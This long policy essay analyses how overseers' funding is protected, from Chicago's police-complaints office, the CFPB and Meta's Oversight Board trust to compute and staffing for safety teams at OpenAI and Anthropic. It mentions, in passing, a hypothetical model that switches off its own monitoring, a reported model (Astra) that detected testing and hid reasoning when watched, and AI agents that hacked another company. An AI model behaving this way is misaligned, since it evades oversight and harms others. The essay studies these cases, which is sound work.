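These objections are strongest against overseers that can fine, license or forbid. An audit office that can only publish findings may waste money or choose poor subjects, but others can ignore its reports. A regulator's errors cost other people money, so the case for outside control of its funding is stronger. A reviewer that can veto a product's release is more like a regulator than an audit office.

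The objections to protected funding do not justify letting the party under examination control the overseer's budget. Outside accountants can check an overseer's spending, other overseers can review its work, and a legislature can reconsider its funding on dates fixed in advance. These checks are slow, so they are harder to use as punishment for a particular report. They are also weaker than a yearly budget vote, because a reviewer can point out waste but cannot stop it, so anyone who defends protected funding has to accept some waste.

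### Fixed shares

Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability investigates complaints against police officers. A 2016 ordinance requires the city to give the office at least 1 per cent of what it appropriates for the police department, excluding grants.

Funding an overseer with a fixed share of the budget of the body it oversees helps keep the overseer's budget from standing still while its mandate expands, because the share grows with that body's budget. With a fixed share, the inspector general for Homeland Security would have gained money when the department did, instead of facing a cut.

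The weak point is the police budget from which the city calculates the share. Suppose Chicago moved $200 million of police costs, such as vehicles and buildings, to another department's budget. The office's minimum would fall by $2 million, though nobody had proposed cutting it. The city might also treat the minimum as a maximum. Campaigners who persuaded the city to shrink its police force would also shrink the office that investigates it, even though last year's complaints would still be waiting. Promising an AI safety team a fixed share of compute likewise requires deciding which compute to count.

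Chicago's city council passed the ordinance and can amend it, so the share restrains officials who draw up the budget more than it restrains the council.

### Multi-year grants

A funder can commit money for several years, so that a harsh report in the first year does not affect the second year's budget. This also lets the overseer hire people for long inquiries, which the council of inspectors general could not do with only ten weeks of funding.

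But a multi-year grant concentrates the threat on the date of renewal. In the earlier model, the threat of a one-year cut put the threshold for softening a report at 1.08. A cut to a three-year grant lasts three years. Just before renewal, the threshold is therefore:

1.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 2.9

This is nearly three times the pressure of a yearly budget. If the payer mostly remembers recent reports, the overseer can be candid early in the grant but has more reason to be careful near the end than it would under a yearly budget.

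A rolling grant avoids the cliff. Each year the payer sets the budget for three years ahead, so a cut in response to this year's report takes three years to arrive. This lowers the threshold only modestly, from 1.08 to about 0.87 (1.2 × 0.729), because a loss three years away still matters. The delay also gives the overseer time to look for other money, and the offended minister may have left office by the time the cut arrives.

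### Approval by a separate body

Another approach still sets the budget every year but gives the decision to someone other than the party being examined. The United Kingdom's National Audit Office, which audits central government, submits its budget to the Public Accounts Commission, a committee of members of Parliament. The commission must consider the Treasury's advice, but it decides for itself what to put to the House of Commons.

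Putting a separate body, such as the legislature, in charge of the overseer's budget answers much of the case against protected funding, because elected people still examine the overseer's spending every year. It fails when that body shares the interests of whoever the overseer examines. A government with a large parliamentary majority may be able to get its own members to cut the budget of an awkward auditor, as Hungary's did with its Fiscal Council. The arrangement also fails when the overseer audits the legislature itself.

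A body with no stake in the overseer's findings will not punish the overseer for them, but it may not mind if inflation slowly erodes the overseer's budget.

### Industry levies and payment pools

A levy makes all the companies in an industry pay for their common overseer. Several US financial regulators have long got most of their money from charges to the institutions they supervise, as Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in an opinion that AIER discusses. Taxpayers save money, and no single company can easily punish the overseer. If 100 banks pay equal shares, a bank that receives a harsh report contributes only 1 per cent of the budget, and the law normally obliges it to keep paying.

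But the companies share an interest in persuading whoever sets the levy's rate to keep it low. Spreading the cost across an industry protects the overseer from pressure by a single company, but not from pressure by a trade association. A levy also loses much of its value if companies can choose between overseers and take their fees with them, because the overseers would then compete for clients. The Gujarat pool prevented this by assigning auditors at random.

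If one company pays 40 per cent of a levy, its failure or departure would hurt the overseer as much as a severe budget cut, so the overseer may hesitate to take action that could drive the company out of business.

### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

A trust protects an overseer's funding more than a grant does, because the payer gives the money away in advance. Meta, then called Facebook, created one in 2019 for the Oversight Board, whose outside experts can reverse the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts and can recommend policy changes. Business Law Today (2019) explains that the company chose Delaware because the state's law lets a founder create a trust to serve a purpose and divide the work flexibly among trustees. Meta initially put in $130 million and later promised another $150 million, which the Oversight Board announced as an "ongoing financial commitment".

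Under the amended trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta cannot take back its contributions. It may swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, but the trustees decide whether the values are equal. The trustees send money to a separate company that runs the Board, so Meta cannot withhold a payment because it dislikes a ruling.

The agreement leaves Meta with other kinds of influence. Meta fills vacancies among the individual trustees and names their chair, although it may not appoint serving members of the Board. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the agreement. Most important, with one narrow exception, the agreement does not require anyone to contribute more money, so Meta still decides whether to pay more, even though it gave up control of the money it had already paid.

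The original gift could not have supported the Board indefinitely. The trust held money to spend down, so the Board was always going to have to ask for more. An endowment that can spend 4 per cent of its value each year without shrinking needs $750 million to pay out $30 million a year. Meta's first two contributions came to $280 million, which would support about $11 million a year indefinitely, or $30 million a year for a little over nine years, not counting investment returns.

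In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years to the Oversight Board, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It also reported that staff expected another round of layoffs. Platformer relied on unnamed sources and gave no sums.

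This may reflect Meta's declining interest in moderation more than a wish to punish the Board, which in April 2025 had rebuked it for "hastily" ending its US fact-checking programme. A company that no longer cares much about moderation has less use for a body that reviews it. Platformer's sources said Meta was saving money to build AI infrastructure and shifting moderation from people to automated systems. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) also placed the news at the end of a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its moderation work.

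On 28 May the Board announced that Meta had agreed to add money to the trust to secure the Board's work through 2028. CNA put the addition at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had pledged for a single year in 2024, though it came on top of money already committed. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza praised Meta's "leadership in building and continuing to support" the Board. He had good reason to be polite, since the Board may soon need to discuss funding for 2029 with Meta.

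Meta can also reduce the Board's work without touching the trust. Platformer reported that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions, although Meta promised in May to keep referring difficult ones. The Board has long wanted to work for other companies as well, which would give it other funders, and the trust's stated purpose already covers other platforms. But changing the Board's charter requires Meta's consent, and in April Meta had so far declined to move forward, according to an Engadget report quoted in GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the Board as a body that "exists at the whim of its creator". That is a fair description of the years after 2028, but it goes too far for the years the trust has already paid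 for, when Meta could not have closed the Board by stopping a payment.

### A right to ask and a duty to pay

One way to protect an overseer's funding is to give it the right to put its budget request before someone other than the executive it examines. US inspectors general have this right, since Congress sees the amount they requested alongside the amount the President proposes.

The right costs almost nothing and leaves elected politicians in charge of the amount. It works best when Congress and the President are rivals, because legislators then have a motive to restore what he has cut, and it does little when they are allies. Legislators may also suspect that an inspector general, like any office, is asking for too much. The right covers only the budget request, so it could not have made the White House budget office release money to the inspectors general's council in 2025.

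Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the WorldCom fraud and others like it. The act requires companies listed on US exchanges to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee" to pay the outside auditor and any advisers the committee hires. The committee, made up of directors independent of management, also appoints and supervises the auditor.

Suppose the auditor finds suspicious entries in July and needs another $2 million to trace them. A fixed share would not provide the money unless the company had grown, and a yearly budget would make the auditor wait for the next one. Under the Act, the committee can approve the extra work and the company has to pay for it, even if the finance chief objects.

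The weak point is the committee, which can decide that very little funding is appropriate. Its members may want to please the chief executive who recommended them, and they often learn from managers what needs examining. The funding duty also covers only outside auditors and advisers, not the salaries of the company's own internal auditors, so a board's approval of the internal audit budget is a separate safeguard.

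### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress wrote a similar duty into the 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees how banks, lenders and debt collectors treat their customers. Each quarter, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must transfer to the CFPB the amount the bureau's director considers "reasonably necessary", up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The congressional committees that decide most agencies' budgets may not review this money, and the director does not need the White House budget office's approval.

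AIER puts the cap at about $785 million for fiscal 2024 and says the CFPB had built up a reserve of about $711 million. The FTC, which Congress funds each year, had $426 million. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson later explained that Congress had feared "powerful regulated entities might capture the annual appropriations process".

At first the law also prevented the President from dismissing the director without a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. In AIER's view this made the funding rule more dangerous, because the President could now dismiss the director at will and so control both the agency's enforcement powers and money that did not depend on Congress.

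An association of payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans, argued that the funding arrangement was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution requires Congress only to identify a source of public money and authorise spending for designated purposes. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that this test would let Congress set up an agency funded entirely by private money.

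The ruling confirmed that Congress may fund an agency this way, but did not require it to continue. The rule had kept the CFPB out of the yearly budget process for 14 years when, in July 2025, Congress used a single law to lower the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent, cutting the most the agency could draw by nearly half. Based on the 2024 figures, the new cap would have been about $425 million, almost exactly the FTC's budget.

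### When the director would not ask

The administration that took office in January 2025 also acted against the CFPB from inside. It halted work across the agency and tried to lay off about 90 per cent of the staff before courts intervened, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). In November 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, announced that he would stop requesting money. He also headed the White House budget office, whose approval the CFPB did not need under the law.

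His legal reason was that the law funds the CFPB from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and there were none to request. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, decided that this phrase meant profits after interest costs, and the Federal Reserve was then paying more in interest than it earned.

National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) describes how three federal judges rejected this argument. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled on 30 December 2025 that earnings meant revenue before expenses, and Judge Edward Davila agreed in March 2026. Vought requested money under protest after courts ordered him to. On 25 September 2026, in a suit by Oregon and other states, Judge Ann Aiken also agreed. She noted that the Office of Legal Counsel had deducted only interest, not the Federal Reserve's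 other expenses, and that its reading would make the CFPB's budget depend on interest rates. She also held that Vought had violated the separation of powers by blocking money that Congress had authorised.

The courts enforced the rule fairly quickly, but the CFPB's conduct had changed anyway. In the year to June 2026 it began one public enforcement action and closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). The agency's new leaders say they want to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims, a policy choice that elected governments may make. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hoped that assured funding would guarantee vigorous oversight. FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* reported that the agency had lost nearly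 30 per cent of its staff since September 2024. The administration wanted to lay off around half of those who remained, but an appeals court declined to let it proceed at once, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

Because the law lets the director decide how much money is reasonably necessary, hostile congressional committees could not underfund the CFPB, but its own director could try to. Vought requested no money, which judges could easily recognise as a refusal to fund the agency. A future director who requested half of what the agency needed, and gave reasons, would be much harder to challenge.

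Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers* reports that Vought also urged a House panel to restrict the CFPB's funding further, saying the agency should not "exist in its current form." On 16 September 2026 a House committee voted 28 to 21 to approve a bill that would replace the transfers from the Federal Reserve with yearly budgets, according to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill* (2026). The full House had not yet considered the bill.

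### Who can still cut

A funding rule protects an overseer only from people who cannot change the rule or reinterpret it. The CFPB's rule protected the agency from the appropriations committees, which had no power over the rule, but not from Congress as a whole, which could pass a new law. It protected the agency from the executive only as far as the courts were willing to enforce it, and it never controlled who would run the agency. Presidents have since gained more control over who runs other US agencies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners at will, as National Law Review's *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook* (2026) reports, though the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be a special case.

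The same test applies to the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can still cut | How fast | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | The body that made the rule; officials who can shrink the amount it applies to | Within a budget year | A new rule is public, but few people notice costs moving elsewhere |
| Multi-year grant | The payer, at renewal | Every few years | Clearly, if the payer published the original terms |
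| Approval by a separate body | The approving body | Yearly | Clearly, if it publishes the request and its decision |
| Endowed trust | The founder, by adding nothing | When the existing money runs out | Poorly, since not giving requires no announcement |
| Industry levy | Whoever sets the rate; companies that can leave | Months to years | The rate is public, but lobbying over it may not be |
| Right to take a request past the executive | The legislature; officials who release the money | Yearly, or at once if officials withhold it | Very clearly for proposals, less so for late payment |
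| Duty to pay what a supervisor decides | The supervisor, by approving less | At once | Poorly, because the supervisor can decide in private |
| CFPB transfers | Congress, by a new law; the director, by asking for less | As fast as Congress can pass a law, or within a quarter | Clearly for a law or a refusal, poorly for a low request |

Somebody can always cut an overseer's funding eventually, so how openly and quickly a cut can be made often matters more than whether it is possible. If the payer must act slowly and in public, the overseer has time to object and outsiders have a chance to connect the cut with a report. A trust offers good protection of this kind until its money runs low, while a duty to pay does so only if the supervisor has to record what the overseer asked for.

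Combining arrangements can make up for some of the weaknesses each has alone. A rolling three-year grant could set the minimum, and a separate body could approve anything above it after examining how the overseer spent the last grant. Legislators would keep their power over budget growth and lose only the power to make sudden cuts. This would also limit the waste that critics fear, since the guaranteed minimum need not cover everything the overseer would like to do.

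A reserve can keep an overseer running while courts enforce the rules that protect its funding. The first ruling against Vought came within two months of his announcement, but the Oregon ruling didn't come until the following September. Judge Aiken declined to issue an injunction about that year's money because the financial year was almost over. An overseer with no savings could have lost its staff long before it won. If the CFPB had spent at the level of its 2024 cap, its reserve would have lasted about 11 months. But a reserve that size also gives critics a reason to say that the overseer has too much money, and the House bill would stop the CFPB from carrying unspent funds into the next year.

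## Safety teams inside AI companies

An AI company pays its safety team's salaries, owns the chips the team uses and decides when the team may see a new model. Managers can change most of these arrangements from one quarter to the next, and the team usually has no trust, levy or reserve of its own to draw on.

### What a team needs and who grants it

Safety researchers need compute because testing a model means running it, often thousands of times, and some experiments require training one. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune magazine investigation, Kahn (2024) reported that management at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave teams compute through a regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Researchers who started a new project between budget meetings could ask for extra "flex" compute, and senior executives decided on those requests too.

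A chief executive can expand a safety team quickly by transferring people from other teams. But new staff also need compute, so a team that doubles in size without getting more of it will spend more of its time waiting for chips.

A safety team also needs access to models before their public release, since a warning after release may be too late. Management decides who may use an unreleased model and has good reason to be strict, because each person with access is another way someone could steal it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive systems. Such precautions may be wise, but they can also delay safety researchers, who must wait for permission.

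Time before release may be the hardest resource for a safety team to get. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Executives sometimes delay a release anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of its lead.

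### How a shortage limits a test

Suppose a new model tries to switch off its own monitoring in one of every 1,000 long tasks. A team that has enough compute to run 1,000 such tasks has a 63 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If it can run only 200, the chance is 18 per cent, so the team will probably report, truthfully, that it saw no attempts. If customers then give the model a million long tasks a day, it will make about 1,000 attempts a day.

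A safety team can show the effect of a compute shortage by reporting how much its test rules out. After 1,000 clean runs, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of tasks. After 200 clean runs, that limit rises to about 1.5 per cent. Reporting both figures lets an executive see how much more the team could have ruled out with the missing compute, which a report of "no attempts observed" would not show.

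Short deadlines tend to rule out long tests, which may be the ones that best show what a model can do on its own. A team with ten days until release can't run a task that takes two weeks. If the team gets late access to the final model, it may have to rely on tests of an earlier version. Its report on a version from a month before release can be accurate, but further training may have changed the model since.

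For research, the loss can be more abrupt because some experiments can't be done in part. A team with 100 chips can run ten experiments that need 10 chips each, but not one that needs 500, even if only the large experiment would show whether a method still works on the biggest models.

Some weaknesses in safety testing do not come from a shortage of resources. According to 80,000 Hours, testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. More chips would not have solved either problem. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A larger budget would not have given them the authority to stop the release.

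### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI said such systems might try to kill or enslave people and admitted it had no way to prevent this. It promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", but never told the team how to calculate that share.

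Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it received far less than this, through the ordinary quarterly budget. Management routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

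The team still produced research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

By then the team had also lost its most powerful member. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Five sources said the team had even more trouble getting compute after the dispute. They believed only Sutskever had enough influence at the company to secure the team's share.

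Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure. On 17 May 2024 he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had spent months "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for compute and was finding it harder and harder to do its research. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. The team had existed for less than one of the four years that the pledge covered.

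Leike's posts drew wide attention to the shortage, but OpenAI had made such statements risky. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or they would lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention this condition. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would have it changed. He also said OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity.

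### How much compute the team received

A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

Kahn's sources had said the team got "far less" than 20 per cent, but they gave no exact figure. One of them mentioned "1% or 2%", but only as an example of how OpenAI might interpret its promise, by giving the team very little for three years and most of its compute in the fourth. That remark doesn't confirm the New Yorker's figure. The two articles may also rely on some of the same people, since few can have known what the team was allocated.

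The evidence that OpenAI fell far short is strong. Six people said so in 2024, Leike complained publicly about compute, and a second publication reached the same conclusion two years later. The exact share is less certain because it depends on which total it is measured against and whether old and new chips count equally.

OpenAI has mostly replied by describing its general approach. In 2024 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". In the passages that Kahn quotes, they did not address Leike's complaint about compute. In the New Yorker's article, Altman said that his instincts differed from much traditional thinking about AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company representative replied "That's not,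 like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction.

### What might explain the refusals

The Superalignment team mainly researched systems that did not yet exist and had no veto, so refusing it chips removed no check on OpenAI's next release. The case shows that managers can withhold needed resources from a group they have publicly called vital, and that a promise did not prevent this when there was no clear way to measure whether it was kept. It does not show that the managers were punishing an overseer.

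No source in Kahn's article links the refusal of a request to an unwelcome finding. The team's best-known result was a success that OpenAI could be proud of. If management turned down most requests regardless of what the team published, the team had nothing to gain by softening its work.

Competition for chips is a simpler explanation. Every team at an AI company wants more of them, and products bring in money sooner than research on AI systems that don't exist yet. One of Kahn's sources, unlike the others, said the team had been short of chips from the start, well before Sutskever voted against Altman. If that is right, the dispute can't have caused the shortage, though the five others could still be right that it got worse afterwards.

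Even if the team's situation worsened after November, there are at least two possible explanations. Altman's allies may have resented the team because its leader had tried to remove him. Or the team may have lost the person who used to win its arguments about compute, and other groups, without any hostility toward it, took what it could no longer defend.

OpenAI's records of requests for flex compute could help separate these explanations. Suppose management approved 30 per cent of each team's requests before the dispute. If the rate then fell to 15 per cent for every team, including Superalignment, chips had probably become scarcer for everyone. If it fell to 5 per cent for Superalignment but stayed at 30 per cent for other teams, the cause was specific to Superalignment. Comparing Superalignment with a team that lost a senior leader for reasons unrelated to a dispute would help distinguish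 resentment from the loss of an advocate. OpenAI has not released such records, so competition is the simplest explanation, though retaliation remains possible.

A tester at OpenAI who saw Superalignment lose compute after its leader opposed the chief executive might conclude that opposition is dangerous, whatever the motive for the cut. Nobody has reported a tester drawing that conclusion.

### The case for leaving allocation to managers

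In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman implicitly defended what the company did. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In practice this meant more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to control later ones. If they were right about where the danger lay, taking chips from Superalignment could have made people safer, provided the chips went to testing rather than products.

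Managers can also argue against a fixed share on practical grounds. An AI company's needs change quickly, and a share set in July may be wrong by December. Somebody has to compare the safety team's proposals with everyone else's, and a team that never has to justify its requests may waste chips on weak experiments, as any office with guaranteed money can. A separate safety budget also leaves out much of what a company spends on safety. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That may be a large sum, and a company could spend it while giving its safety researchers hardly anything.

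A monitoring budget pays for watching the models, but a safety team can also ask whether the monitoring works. A company that counts both as "safety" could increase its total safety spending while cutting the team whose findings might embarrass it.

Managers may also need less flexibility than they suppose. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and "capability research", which makes AI models more powerful. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long a new capability may be delayed. Gan asked whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research.

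Giving a safety team compute that would otherwise serve customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking the compute from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but makes customers wait longer for better models. If finishing development would improve customers' service enough, it is better to take the compute from customers alone. Otherwise, it is better to take some from capability research too.

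If a company is choosing among the rules Gan tested that give safety a constant share, it loses little by committing to one before it knows how well safety research will work. Managers would therefore gain little by waiting to find out. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable. This could include a good deal of safety work, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

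In Gan's baseline, early safety work that customers pay for lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent under a more hopeful starting assumption. These figures follow from numbers that Gan put into the model and are not a forecast. They suggest that delaying safety work raises the risk of a catastrophe, which a manager who turns down a request "for this quarter" may overlook.

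The managers' case is strongest for long-term research, where nobody knows which project will succeed. It is much weaker for a team that tests a model about to go on sale. The executive who decides how much compute the testers get may also be responsible for the release date, and another three weeks of tests could delay the release.

### Staff moves and delays in 2026

In 2026 executives used the same discretion to give safety work more resources, and events that summer had given them reasons to do so. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and at first nobody noticed. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over fears that the industry's self-improving tools could destroy humanity. A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly that he put the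 chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training by August, while Anthropic, according to Constantin, saw no need to pause. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could work on safety and security. The company later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

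On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described this and other steps his company had taken voluntarily, and proposed a law to govern advanced AI. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values) and to protect the model from theft.

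According to Mathur, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from teams that train its models or run them for customers. The company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. For comparison, OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed.

Only some of this work is oversight. Engineers who fix security holes do valuable work protecting the company's systems from outsiders, but they do not check their own managers. Anthropic says it has found and repaired more than 18,000 such holes. Staff who study whether the company can monitor its models come closer to oversight, because their findings might delay a release. Both groups still depend on the managers who transferred them, and a transfer does not by itself give them chips to work with.

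Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that the rule is meant to help prevent AI systems from building their successors without people involved. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The rule therefore also gives safety researchers two weeks with the newest model before their colleagues can use it to build the next one, although Anthropic decides which projects count as safety.

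UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Tech Trenches points out that the company kept selling new products during this time and had released updated versions of its leading models on 9 November, though it was also withholding some newer models from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse.

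A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The text announced no transfer of staff or compute, so its effect on OpenAI's safety teams will depend on later decisions by the same executives.

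### What could stop a reversal

A chief executive who can move 100 people to safety work in November can also move them back three months later. Many of the people Anthropic transferred had been training its models, so they could easily return to their old jobs, and a rival's new release would give the company a strong reason to ask them to.

Outsiders might not notice if a company breaks a commitment to safety work. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether anyone could verify the pause. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the staff moves were costly too, and a third expected that someone inside would expose a fake pause. The Superalignment case gives some support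 to that expectation, since insiders did eventually talk, but it took them ten months, and by then OpenAI was closing the team.

Investors may provide some protection, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. According to Tech Trenches, the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its filing for the share sale, dated 26 October. Tech Trenches is a critic, but it accepts that some delay occurred because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Securities law may therefore discourage Anthropic from inventing a delay, but it does not require the company to continue one.

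Shareholders could also push the other way. Anthropic's market value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Scripps News describes pressure on the company to meet Wall Street's expectations while keeping its safety values. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but it is hard to tell whether investors minded the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

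Amodei puts more faith in recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that cuts its safety team could lose researchers it badly wants. But this works only for practices that applicants can see, and they can't see a compute budget. Only insiders knew of the refusals that followed OpenAI's public 20 per cent pledge.

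Competitors who do not make the 2026 changes are the most direct threat to them. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Shared limits would reduce this pressure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on how well its models predict text, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard.

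Such a limit would give managers a selfish reason to fund safety work, because a company that neglected research on monitoring could not move past the limit. It would also put that research under more pressure. If billions of dollars depend on whether the monitoring is good enough, the people who judge it will need protection from those who want them to approve it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He published its own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but said that text prediction had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could presumably use that stage to make its models much more capable without coming closer to the limit.

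Outside evaluators who work within a company could tell the public if it moved people or chips away from safety. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, with employee-like access, and says they have started. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the idea but objects that the companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. To detect and report a shift away from safety, evaluators would need to see staff lists and compute budgets as well as models, and be free to publish what they found.

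Amodei says he hopes to "formalize" Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, and he wants Congress to impose similar duties on every company. Amodei's five principles, as Mathur lists them, cover risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI and control of the pace of development. A regulator with these powers could block a dangerous model, but none of the five principles would guarantee a company's own safety team any staff or chips.

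## Promising safety work a fixed share of compute

A company can limit its managers' discretion by promising its safety teams a fixed share of its compute. The promise looks like protected funding, because the teams do not have to argue for their compute every quarter. If the company triples its compute and safety work keeps 5 per cent, the teams also have three times as much for testing models that are probably larger and harder to test.

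A company writes its own promise of compute for safety work and can usually drop it without anyone's approval, whereas the budget share for the investigators who oversee Chicago's police can be changed only by a new ordinance. Even a company that intends to keep its promise must first decide what total the share applies to, over what period, which activities count as safety work and who checks the figures. If any of these is left undefined, a promise that sounds large can commit little compute to safety.

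### What OpenAI might have promised

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years. The 20 per cent therefore applied only to the compute OpenAI had at the time, when its total was growing fast.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then, used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that. On the narrowest reading, the team was due a fifth of those 100 units once, or 5 units a year for four years. On a looser reading, it was due a fifth of those 100 units every year, or 20 units a year. On the most generous reading, it was due a fifth of all the compute OpenAI used.

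| Year | Total use | Share at 5 units a year | Share at 20 units a year | Units needed for a constant 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 540 |

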